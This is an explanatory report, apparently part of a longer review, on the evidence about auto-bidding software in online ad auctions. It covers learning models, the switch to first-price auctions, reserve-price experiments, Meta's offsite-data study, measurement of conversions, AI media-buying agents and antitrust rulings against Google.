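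Most of the learning model's advantage in ordinary periods comes from its small steps. When the researchers penalized large bid changes in the best-reply model, its error fell from 27.4% to 11.8%. Real bidders therefore seem to move gradually in a profitable direction, but the study doesn't distinguish cautious software from people who adjust their bids a little at a time.

When the model allowed advertisers to value their share of the available clicks as well as profit, the average prediction error fell further, from 12.0% to 10.8%, and predictions improved for 68% of advertisers. Noti and Syrgkanis see this as strong evidence that advertisers also value being seen. But a budget or cost target can also make an advertiser depart from the most profitable bid, and the study doesn't test those explanations.

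*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) infers bidders' values by making the stronger assumption that they use one particular learning algorithm. This works for any auction format, but the estimates will be wrong if bidders use a different algorithm.

### The switch to first-price auctions

When a seller switches from second-price to first-price auctions, a rational, profit-maximising bidder should lower its bids immediately. In the simplest models, where bidders are alike, the average price then stays the same.

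In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2022) studied four such switches on Xandr's ad exchange. Websites switched at different times, so the researchers could compare them with similar sites that still used second-price auctions. Prices jumped after every switch.

| Switch | Websites | Immediate price rise per thousand impressions | Time until the rise disappeared |
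|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | $0.45 (73%) | More than 60 days |
| September 2019 | 44 | $1.62 (34%) | About 60 days |
| April 2020 | 15 | $1.25 (41%) | About 30 days |
| June 2020 | 1 | $0.89 (63%) | About 30 days |

Goke and colleagues conclude that some bidders didn't lower their bids enough at first but learned to do so, and learned faster with each switch to first-price auctions. Almost all the bidders were software that demand-side platforms ran for advertisers, so the learning could have come from an algorithm that adapts or from engineers who rewrote it. Google's switch in 2019 also gave these companies a strong reason to prepare for first-price auctions before 2020.

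The exchange also supplied a bidding algorithm, the closest equivalent in these studies to today's platform-run agents. After the 2017 switch, the price paid by advertisers using it rose by 39%, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. For other bidders, the price rose by 84% and stayed high for the full 60 days. The initial rise was also smaller for the algorithm's users in two of the other three switches. Goke and colleagues attribute the difference to greater sophistication, but the exchange coordinated the switches and could prepare its own software for them. Larger bidders did not consistently adjust better than smaller ones.

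The researchers had only daily revenue and sales figures, so they couldn't see whether bids fell. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, had bid data from another platform, which switched all at once in early 2019. On the large website they studied, prices rose, then returned to their previous level after about five weeks. They then examined 19 million bids by four big demand-side platforms on 11 ads that ran from a month before the switch to three months after it.

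To judge whether bids had fallen enough, they assumed that a bidder prefers its bid to any lower one. Suppose a bid of $1 wins half of the auctions and a bid of 80 cents would win 40%. The higher bid is better only if an impression is worth more than $1.80, since at that value both bids earn an average of 40 cents per auction. Before the switch, a bidder's best bid was its full value, so if this bidder bid $1.10 then, it is now bidding too much.

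On average, bids for the 11 ads fell by only about 5%. The values needed to justify the new bids were at least 30% higher than before the switch, and this gap didn't shrink over three months. Bidders adjusted too little on about three-quarters of the ads, and advertisers paid about 35% more per thousand impressions. Results also differed between ads handled by the same company, so differences in bidding skill between companies don't fully explain the problem.

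These bidders' behavior can't explain why the website's prices came back down. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that the companies may have adjusted their bids on newer ads, or that other bidders may have adjusted or left. The 11 ads aren't typical of the market, because few ads run for four months, and long-running ones may be the ones nobody checks.

The test also assumes that the bidders maximise profit. A value maximiser that bids uniformly to meet a cost target doesn't bid below its target rate in a first-price auction, so small reductions may not be a mistake. But if its target had been binding before the switch, its average cost shouldn't have risen by about a third, unless it was also getting better impressions. A fixed budget doesn't fit the data either, because the ads on average won more than twice as many impressions in the first two months, at higher prices. The researchers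 suggest that the bidders weren't paying enough attention, which fits these figures better.

### Buyers who bid less when the minimum price rises

Changes in reserve prices can reveal whether a buyer has a financial limit. In a second-price auction, a profit maximiser with no limits bids its value regardless of the reserve, but an agent with a cost target may have to bid less when the reserve rises.

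In the earlier example, ten conversions were available at each of five prices, from $2 to $14, and the agent with a $6 target bid $14. If the seller sets a reserve of $5.50 per conversion, the two cheapest groups cost $110 instead of $60. The agent has less room under its target for expensive conversions, so it lowers its bid to $8 and buys 35 conversions instead of 45.

*Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) reports a field experiment that randomised reserve prices on Google's ad exchange. A "significant set" of buyers lowered their bids when reserves rose. The paper shows that a minimum required return on investment can explain this behaviour.

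A budget can have the same effect, because higher prices use it up sooner. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some buyers have a financial limit than that the limit is a required return. It is still the most direct evidence here against the idea that buyers are unconstrained profit maximisers, because the researchers changed reserve prices at random and measured how buyers changed their bids.

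*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports another field experiment, which varied reserve prices at a major publisher. It found evidence that advertisers need to buy a minimum number of impressions to reach enough people. An advertiser with such a minimum might have to raise its bid when a higher reserve shuts it out of auctions. Some buyers may have this minimum and others may not, since a brand campaign often aims for reach while a shop usually cares about its cost per sale.

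Revenue alone can't show which model is right, because a seller can earn more from higher reserves even if some buyers respond by bidding less. In that experiment, reserve prices raised the publisher's revenue by 35% compared with no reserve. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) also reports a substantial increase from a large experiment in search advertising, as standard theory predicts.

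### Advertisers who copy the suggested bid

Some people accept the platform's suggested bid instead of calculating or learning the best one. Zhu and Song (2024), in *Design Information Disclosure under Bidder Heterogeneity in Online Advertising Auctions*, studied wedding businesses that set their own bids on a Chinese platform similar to Yelp. In August 2019, the platform began showing advertisers in Xi'an the bids that would have won each of the top three positions the day before. A button labelled "Use This Price" entered the suggested bid.

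Among advertisers that bid at this level, 88 copied a suggestion exactly at least once, and did so in about 13.5% of their bid changes, while 99 never did. Before the change, the two groups bid similar amounts. Afterwards, the copiers raised their bids and the others' bids stayed about the same.

Compared with Chengdu, a similar city without suggestions, average bids in Xi'an rose by 35% and the cost per click by 19%. The gap lasted until the end of September, when the peak season for wedding advertising ended.

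Zhu and Song prove that copying the suggested bid can't be a best reply, because it would almost never equal an advertiser's most profitable bid. The proof doesn't show that advertisers lose much by copying, since a suggested bid can be close to the best one and saves effort. The increase in bids is stronger evidence against rational bidding, because the suggestions were based on what it took to win the top positions, not on what a click was worth to the advertiser.

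The copying is hard to explain with a model of learning or optimal bidding. Zhu and Song think people most likely copy the suggestion because copying takes little thought and because the suggestion serves as an anchor for those with less experience. They can't separate these explanations without a laboratory experiment.

### What changes when the platform runs the bidder

These results don't carry over directly to the agents that Google, Meta and OpenAI now supply. The wedding advertisers in Xi'an set their own bids, and most bidders on Xandr used outside software. Even Zhu and Song's 2024 paper uses data from 2019.

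The newest evidence on platform-run agents is agency data showing that budget-limited campaigns largely stopped beating their targets after Google changed its software in August 2026. A researcher who saw only the bids might have mistaken the effect of this change for learning, or for a sudden rise in how much advertisers valued a sale.

A platform that runs the agent knows the target or budget behind each bid, but not whether the advertiser reported its real limit. To find out, researchers would have to study how advertisers change their targets. Advertisers do this less often than software changes bids, so there is less data to learn from. Most researchers would also need the platform's cooperation, because rivals and outside observers can't see the targets or the predictions that turn them into bids.

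## What has auto-bidding done to prices, advertisers and platforms?

Auto-bidding seems to lower what advertisers pay to gain each customer when the agent can learn from their sales data. It also seems to benefit platforms at the expense of advertisers that bid without the platform's information. Its effect on ad prices across a whole market is unknown. Measuring it would require a platform to withdraw its agents from some markets at random, and no platform has published such a test.

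### What the platform's agent knows

Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues (2025) address the question most directly in *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*. They combine experimental evidence from search auctions with counterfactual simulations, which calculate how a market would look under conditions nobody has observed. They conclude that a platform can use its superior information to raise its revenue significantly, and that independent advertisers lose as a result. The simulations rely on assumptions about how bidders would respond to a different market, so their estimates are less certain than direct measurements.

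This information is mostly signals about the searcher that Google's agent can use during the auction and outside tools can't. Until 2019, even Search Ads 360, Google's own tool for managing campaigns across several search engines, set its bids without them. According to Google's *Unlock the power of auction-time bidding in Search Ads 360*, a company document made public through antitrust litigation, auction-time bidding sets a distinct bid for every query, based on signals available in Google Ads.

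This can hurt a rival. Suppose, for example, that a platform runs second-price auctions, and that a sale earns shop A $60 and shop B $40. Half of all clicks come from people who are ready to buy, and 8% of them buy. The other half come from browsers, and 2% of them buy. A click from someone ready to buy is therefore worth $4.80 to A and $3.20 to B, while a click from a browser is worth $1.20 to A and 80 cents to B.

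If neither shop can tell the two kinds of click apart, A bids its average value of $3, B bids $2, and A wins every click. Suppose B then switches to the platform's agent, which can tell them apart, while A keeps its outside tool. B's agent bids $3.20 for the good clicks and wins them all. A is left with the poor ones, and its conversion rate falls from 5% to 2%. If A assumes that 2% is the rate for all clicks, it cuts its bid to $1.20.

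| Who can tell the clicks apart | A's profit | B's profit | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shop | $1.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| B only, while A still bids $3 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $1.90 |
| B only, after A cuts its bid to $1.20 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Both shops | $1.00 | $0 | $2.00 |

The figures are averages over all the clicks on offer. A is wrong to cut its bid. If it bid more than $3.20, it would again win every click, at an average of $2. But its own results make a lower bid look better, because they cover only the clicks it won.

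The example explains A's loss better than the platform's gain, since revenue is no higher in the last row than in the first. But A is 80 cents a click better off with the platform's agent than without it, so the platform could keep part of that difference, for instance by raising the reserve price, and A would still switch.

Decarolis and colleagues also find that platforms prefer selling a bidding service to selling the data behind it. One likely reason is that the service lets the platform control how its predictions are used. If A could buy the predictions, it could feed them to its own software and look for the cheapest way to use them. The platform's agent uses the predictions without revealing them to A.

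*Context information increases revenue in ad auctions* (2020) uses a policy change on an ad exchange to study the effect of information separately. For one month, the exchange told a single buyer, a demand-side platform that bid for several advertisers, which site each ad would appear on. The paper estimates what that buyer would otherwise have done from a weighted mix of other buyers that had behaved similarly before the change (a "synthetic" buyer). It concludes that this kind of information raises auction revenue. With only one treated buyer, though, the method can't easily separate the effect of the information from anything else that happened to that buyer that month.

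This finding seems to conflict with the simulations by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in which the seller earned more when algorithms had less detailed data, but the two involved different kinds of information. The simulations hid rivals' bids, while the exchange disclosed what was for sale. Buyers may bid more for the best items if they can identify them, but knowing each other's bids can help them find ways to pay less. A platform that supplies the bidding agent can use information about what is for sale on its customers' behalf and keep rivals' bids hidden from everyone.

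### An experiment on 70,909 campaigns

The strongest experiment on outcomes for advertisers comes from Meta. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Meta's software improves when it has data on purchases made on advertisers' own websites and apps. The software uses these data to predict who will buy and directs the advertiser's budget toward them.

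For one week in the autumn of 2021, the researchers ran the same experiment inside each of 70,909 live campaigns.

1. They set aside 5% of the campaign's audience and budget, and Meta aimed the ads at likely buyers, as usual.
2. They set aside another 5%, in which Meta aimed the same ads at people likely to click.
3. In each group, they randomly chose 10% of users who would not see the ads. When the campaign won an auction for one of these users, Meta showed the ad that would have appeared if the campaign hadn't existed.
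4. They compared purchases by users in the two parts of each group. The difference is the number of customers that the ads caused.

Most of these small experiments were too noisy to interpret alone, so the researchers pooled them to estimate the spread of results. When Meta aimed ads at likely buyers, the median cost of a customer who wouldn't otherwise have bought was $38.16. The cost was below $5.86 for a tenth of campaigns and above $241.95 for another tenth. When Meta aimed ads at people likely to click, the median campaign gained 6.2 fewer such customers per $1,000, which raises the $38.16 cost by 31% to $49.93. Around 90% of campaigns did worse without purchase data.

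Small advertisers lost much more than large ones. Ads aimed at buyers also brought in more customers per dollar, measured by purchases six months later. The researchers are cautious about this second result because the advertisers may have shown those people more ads in the meantime.

Meta's software ran the delivery in both groups, so the experiment shows the value of giving the software the right goal and the data to pursue it, not the value of automated bidding over bidding by hand. It also estimates only the effect of one advertiser giving up purchase data. If all advertisers did, ad prices might change, but the researchers don't estimate that effect.

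The study also has some smaller limitations. The click-seeking group used a simpler model than Meta's real one, with a cost per purchase about 10% higher, although the researchers report that correcting for this hardly changed the main result. They also couldn't see purchases in physical shops or by people who had opted out of tracking. Their main sample leaves out the 63% of campaigns too small to meet Meta's recommended minimum of 50 conversions a week. When they included these campaigns, the cost per customer was higher, but the proportional loss was similar.

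Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the study, and one of them owns shares in it. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but couldn't stop its publication. Reassuringly, 94% of the advertisers who saw the recruitment notice stayed in the experiment. Studies that depend on advertisers volunteering to run tests cover a much narrower group.

### Conversions counted and conversions caused

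Few advertisers run an experiment like this one. They mostly judge an agent by the conversions the platform reports. The platform counts a sale when someone saw or clicked an ad and then bought, which doesn't show whether the person would have bought anyway.

Suppose 900 people see an ad, 45 of them buy, and the ad costs $180. The reported cost is $4 per sale. If 4% of similar people who didn't see the ad also bought, 36 of the 45 sales would have happened without the ad. The ad caused nine sales, at $20 each.

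An agent that learns from counted conversions will look for people who are likely to buy, whether or not the ad changes their mind. A regular customer might buy 20% of the time without seeing an ad and 21% of the time after seeing one, while a newcomer might buy 1% of the time without the ad and 4% with it. The agent will bid about five times as much to reach the regular customer, although the ad raises that customer's chance of buying by only one percentage point and the newcomer's by three. Wernerfelt and colleagues point out that Meta's method doesn't guarantee purchases that wouldn't have happened anyway, which is why they needed groups of users who saw no ads.

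An average-cost target makes the problem worse, because the cheap conversions that let an agent pay more than the target elsewhere may be ones the ads didn't cause. In the earlier worked example, an agent with a $6 target bought ten conversions at $2 and used the savings to buy others at $14. If those ten cheap conversions were regular customers who were going to buy anyway, the agent gained only 35 sales for its $270, at $7.71 each, but the reported average would still be $6.

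The same confusion arises on shopping sites, where an ad can take a sale from the same product's free listing. Moshary, in *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, analysed an experiment in which an unnamed e-commerce platform hid all sponsored search ads from 3% of its visitors. The ads took business from the free listings and lowered total transactions on the site, but the platform still gained because advertising revenue more than made up for the lost commissions. The experiment concerned ads in general on one site, not auto-bidding specifically, but a bidding agent on such a site would count the diverted sales as successes.

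An advertiser can test an agent's real effect by withholding ads from a random group of users or regions, or estimate it with a statistical model of how total sales respond to spending. Google and Meta both offer such models for free, called Meridian and Robyn respectively, as the marketing-software vendor Intempt notes. Both work offline on total spending and sales, with experiments to calibrate them. They help an advertiser decide how much to spend on each channel, but they can't correct the individual predictions from which an agent learns.

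### How the other evidence ranks

Platforms report much larger gains than independent researchers find, mostly from weaker study designs. In *Google Ads auction-time bidding comes to Search Ads 360*, Krueger (2019), a Google product manager, wrote that hundreds of advertisers who switched on auction-time bidding in a trial saw 15% to 30% more conversions on average, at the same or a better return. These advertisers chose to take part, and the announcement doesn't describe a control group. Companies that are growing, or that have just fixed their sales tracking, are more likely to try a new tool and would have gained conversions without it.

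Smart Bidding Exploration lets Google's agent miss its return target by a set margin so that it can try searches it would otherwise skip. Campaigns that used it got 19% more conversions on average, according to internal Google data from March and April 2025 that PPC Land reported. But a looser target should produce more conversions even if the agent learns nothing. In the worked example, moving from a $4 target to a $6 one raises conversions from 30 to 45, and the extra 15 cost $10 each. Without knowing how the average cost per conversion changed, we can't tell from the 19% figure whether advertisers were better off.

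Agencies have run their own comparisons. Search Engine Land's *Going head to head with Google Smart Bidding* describes one in which Google's agent got more clicks at a lower price per click, and attributes this to signals that other bidding platforms lack. The article advises caution about the result. The interference that Li and Tang described can also affect such tests.

The table ranks the evidence by how well each design separates the effect of the software from everything else.

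| Evidence | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wernerfelt and colleagues, with Meta | Random assignment inside 70,909 campaigns, with users who saw no ads | Without purchase data, a caused customer costs 31% more at the median |
| Zhou and colleagues, at Pinterest | Randomised test for seven days | Tuning the controller cuts click costs by 0.25% |
| Decarolis and colleagues | Experiment combined with simulations | Platform revenue rises and independent advertisers lose |
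| *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions* | One buyer compared with a synthetic one | Information about the site raises revenue |
| Krueger, at Google | Advertisers who chose to switch | 15–30% more conversions |
| Google's figures on exploration | Internal averages, with a looser target | 19% more conversions |

The rows measure different things, so the 0.25% and 31% figures are compatible. Pinterest improved a controller that already worked well, while the Meta experiment removed the main thing its software was trying to predict. Comparing advertisers that use auto-bidding with those that don't would answer the question most simply, but that comparison is missing. It is also becoming harder to make, because most of Google's advertisers have already switched and those who still bid by hand are probably unusual. Automated bidding accounted for 60% of ad spending in 2023, according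 to a presentation by Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2024), *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?*

Auto-bidding could also save advertisers work, but none of these studies measures that. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries from DoubleVerify, an ad-measurement company that also sells bidding software. The share using AI bidding tools from outside companies rose from 42% to 50% in a year, but time spent on manual adjustments fell by only 14 minutes, to just under ten hours a week. People remember only roughly how they spend their time, and the survey can't show how long the work would take without the software.

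### Why rising ad prices prove little

Trade reports often connect automation with rising ad prices, and prices have risen in some markets. The analytics company DataBeat found that the average price of a thousand ad impressions in the American programmatic market, where software trades display and video ads, was 51% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier. However, PPC Land attributes part of that rise to a weak 2025 and part to two events that concentrated demand in June.

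The figures also combine markets that moved in different directions. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the price of ads in apps rose by 50%, from $1.13 to $1.70 per thousand impressions. In April, prices on internet-connected television were almost 26% lower than a year before, although the overall average rose by a third. A change in automation is only one of many possible causes, and most buyers in this market were already using software to bid in 2025.

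Even if auto-bidding did raise click prices, it might not have hurt advertisers. Suppose an agent stops buying $2 clicks that lead to a sale 5% of the time and starts buying $3 clicks that lead to a sale 10% of the time. The price of a click rises by half, but the cost of a sale falls from $40 to $30. Trade averages would show only the higher click price.

### AI agents that buy the media

AI media-buying agents are a newer kind of software that makes decisions auto-bidders leave to people, such as planning a campaign, choosing where to advertise, and moving the budget as results come in. They can deal directly with sellers' software through shared standards such as the Ad Context Protocol, which six companies launched in October 2025.

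The first broad comparison of the prices paid by AI agents and conventional buyers appeared in DataBeat's *US Programmatic Trends Report* of 22 June 2026, which covers May. DataBeat's network handles over $55 million of ad revenue a month. According to PPC Land's account of the report, AI agents took part in 86% fewer auctions than conventional buyers and paid less for what they won. The widely repeated figure of 13.4% is how much more conventional buyers paid, which means the agents paid about 12% less.

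| May 2026 | AI agents | Conventional buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per thousand impressions | $6.13 | $6.95 |
| Share of opportunities that became impressions | 0.204% | 0.183% |
| Publisher's revenue per million opportunities | $12.51 | $12.72 |

The last row is the product of the first two. If PPC Land is right about what "fill rate" means in the second row, the agents' higher success rate almost made up for their lower prices, and publishers earned about 2% less from each opportunity. DataBeat doesn't explain how it calculated the rate, so this is only a rough check.

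The conventional buyers in this comparison are people who also use bidding software, so the figures don't measure how auto-bidding affects prices. They also don't show that the agents got better value. DataBeat attributes the difference to agents choosing more selectively, but PPC Land points out that desirable ad slots usually attract more competition and cost more. Agents would also win more often and pay less if they looked for slots few others wanted. To tell these explanations apart, DataBeat would need to compare prices for the same kind of slot on the same sites, along with the sales that followed.

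Suppliers had reported much more dramatic results from single tests. PubMatic, an ad exchange company that sells an operating system for such agents, and the agency Butler/Till said that a campaign in December 2025 delivered 40% more impressions than comparable activity and was 5.5 times as cost-efficient for the agency. PubMatic also supplies some of DataBeat's data. Rijo (2026), *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering them*, describes a television test that returned five times its media cost of $25,000. It also describes agencies keeping audit logs of their agents' decisions and capping how much text the underlying models may process each day, since the agencies pay for it. The cost of running an agent would reduce any savings it makes on ads.

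### Could it raise the price of shoes?

Two economic models suggest that auto-bidding could change the prices consumers pay for advertised products, but neither measures whether it has.

Bergemann and colleagues study managed campaigns, in which an advertiser gives the platform a budget and a general goal and the platform does the rest. In their model, advertisers can sell both through the platform and in their own stores, and prices in those stores are higher with managed campaigns than when advertisers bid in auctions.

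The platform can affect a shop's price because shoppers who see an ad can also check the shop's website. Suppose 100 people visit the website directly each day. All of them would buy at $40, but only 70 would buy at $50 and 40 at $60. Ignoring the cost of the goods, the shop does best at $40. Now the platform brings another 100 shoppers, each willing to pay $60. The shop can't charge them more than the price on its website, because they would buy there instead. From both groups, it would take in $8,000 at $40, $8,500 at $50 and $8,400 at $60. It therefore raises its price to $50, and 30 of its direct customers no longer buy.

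The better the platform is at finding shoppers who will pay a lot, the more the shop has to gain from protecting its price to them. Bergemann and Bonatti (2024) make an earlier version of this argument in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*. They find that a managed campaign is the most profitable arrangement for a monopoly platform and matches products to shoppers efficiently. In their model, sellers offer better quality at lower unit prices on the platform than off it, and the platform's information advantage strengthens its bargaining position against them.

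The result depends on the platform being a monopolist that designs the arrangement to maximise its own revenue. Products such as Performance Max automate bids and placements, but it isn't clear how closely they resemble the theory's managed campaign. If shops can reach the same shoppers elsewhere, the platform has less power to make such an arrangement work.

On a shopping site such as Amazon, the ad and the sale happen in the same place, so any effect on product prices has to come from competition between sellers there. Saremi and Subramanian (2025), in *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on E-Commerce Platforms*, model Amazon's dynamic bidding, which adjusts a seller's bid to each shopper's predicted likelihood of buying from that seller. They find that in their model, where sellers offer products that suit different tastes, dynamic bidding may lead sellers to set higher prices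 to limit competition for the ads.

More precise targeting therefore may not raise sales per click. If the software finds shoppers who are a quarter more likely to buy at a given price, but sellers' higher prices put off a fifth of those who would have bought, the conversion rate is back where it started. A seller that looked only at its conversion rate might conclude that the targeting didn't work, when in fact higher prices had offset the gain.

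The same link could also lower product prices. If sellers' agents learned to bid less against each other, as some simulated agents do, each sale would cost less in advertising, and competition might force sellers to pass some of the savings on to buyers. Data on product prices before and after a site introduced automated bidding would help to decide between these possibilities, particularly if the site introduced it in some product categories before others.

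### What regulators and courts have found

In a 2020 study of online advertising, which Bergemann and colleagues quote, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority argued that a platform with market power can charge advertisers more, and that it may be able to do so in ways including reserve prices and "mechanisms such as automated bidding". The authority reported that 40% to 50% of Google's British search revenue in 2019 came from advertisers using automated bidding. It did not establish that Google had used its bidding agent to raise prices.

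In the American search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. He found that Google had charged more for those ads than a competitive market would have allowed. This is the firmest finding about prices, but it concerns Google's power over search and its control of the auction, and it doesn't establish how much the bidding agent raised prices, if at all.

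Part of that case was about who gets to use the bidder's information. A group of states complained that Google built auction-time bidding into Search Ads 360 for its own search ads but was slow to offer the same for Microsoft's, although advertisers used the tool to buy from both. The judge ruled that Google was not liable for this conduct. A company may therefore supply a better bidder for its own auctions than for a rival's without breaking American antitrust law, at least on the facts of that case.

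In April 2025 Google lost a second American antitrust case, over the technology that websites use to sell display ads. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software publishers use to manage their ad space. She rejected the claim about the networks through which advertisers buy those ads, because the government had not proved that they were a separate market that Google monopolised.

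The European Commission went further on the buying side, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own ad exchange, in part through the way Google Ads and Display & Video 360 place bids. It found that Google Ads had avoided rival exchanges and bid mainly on Google's. Advertisers using these tools had let Google decide where their bids went, and Google's choice strengthened its own exchange. The offence was the harm to competing exchanges and to the publishers and advertisers who might have used them. The Commission did not have to decide whether a platform's agent must also seek the lowest price for the advertiser it bids for.
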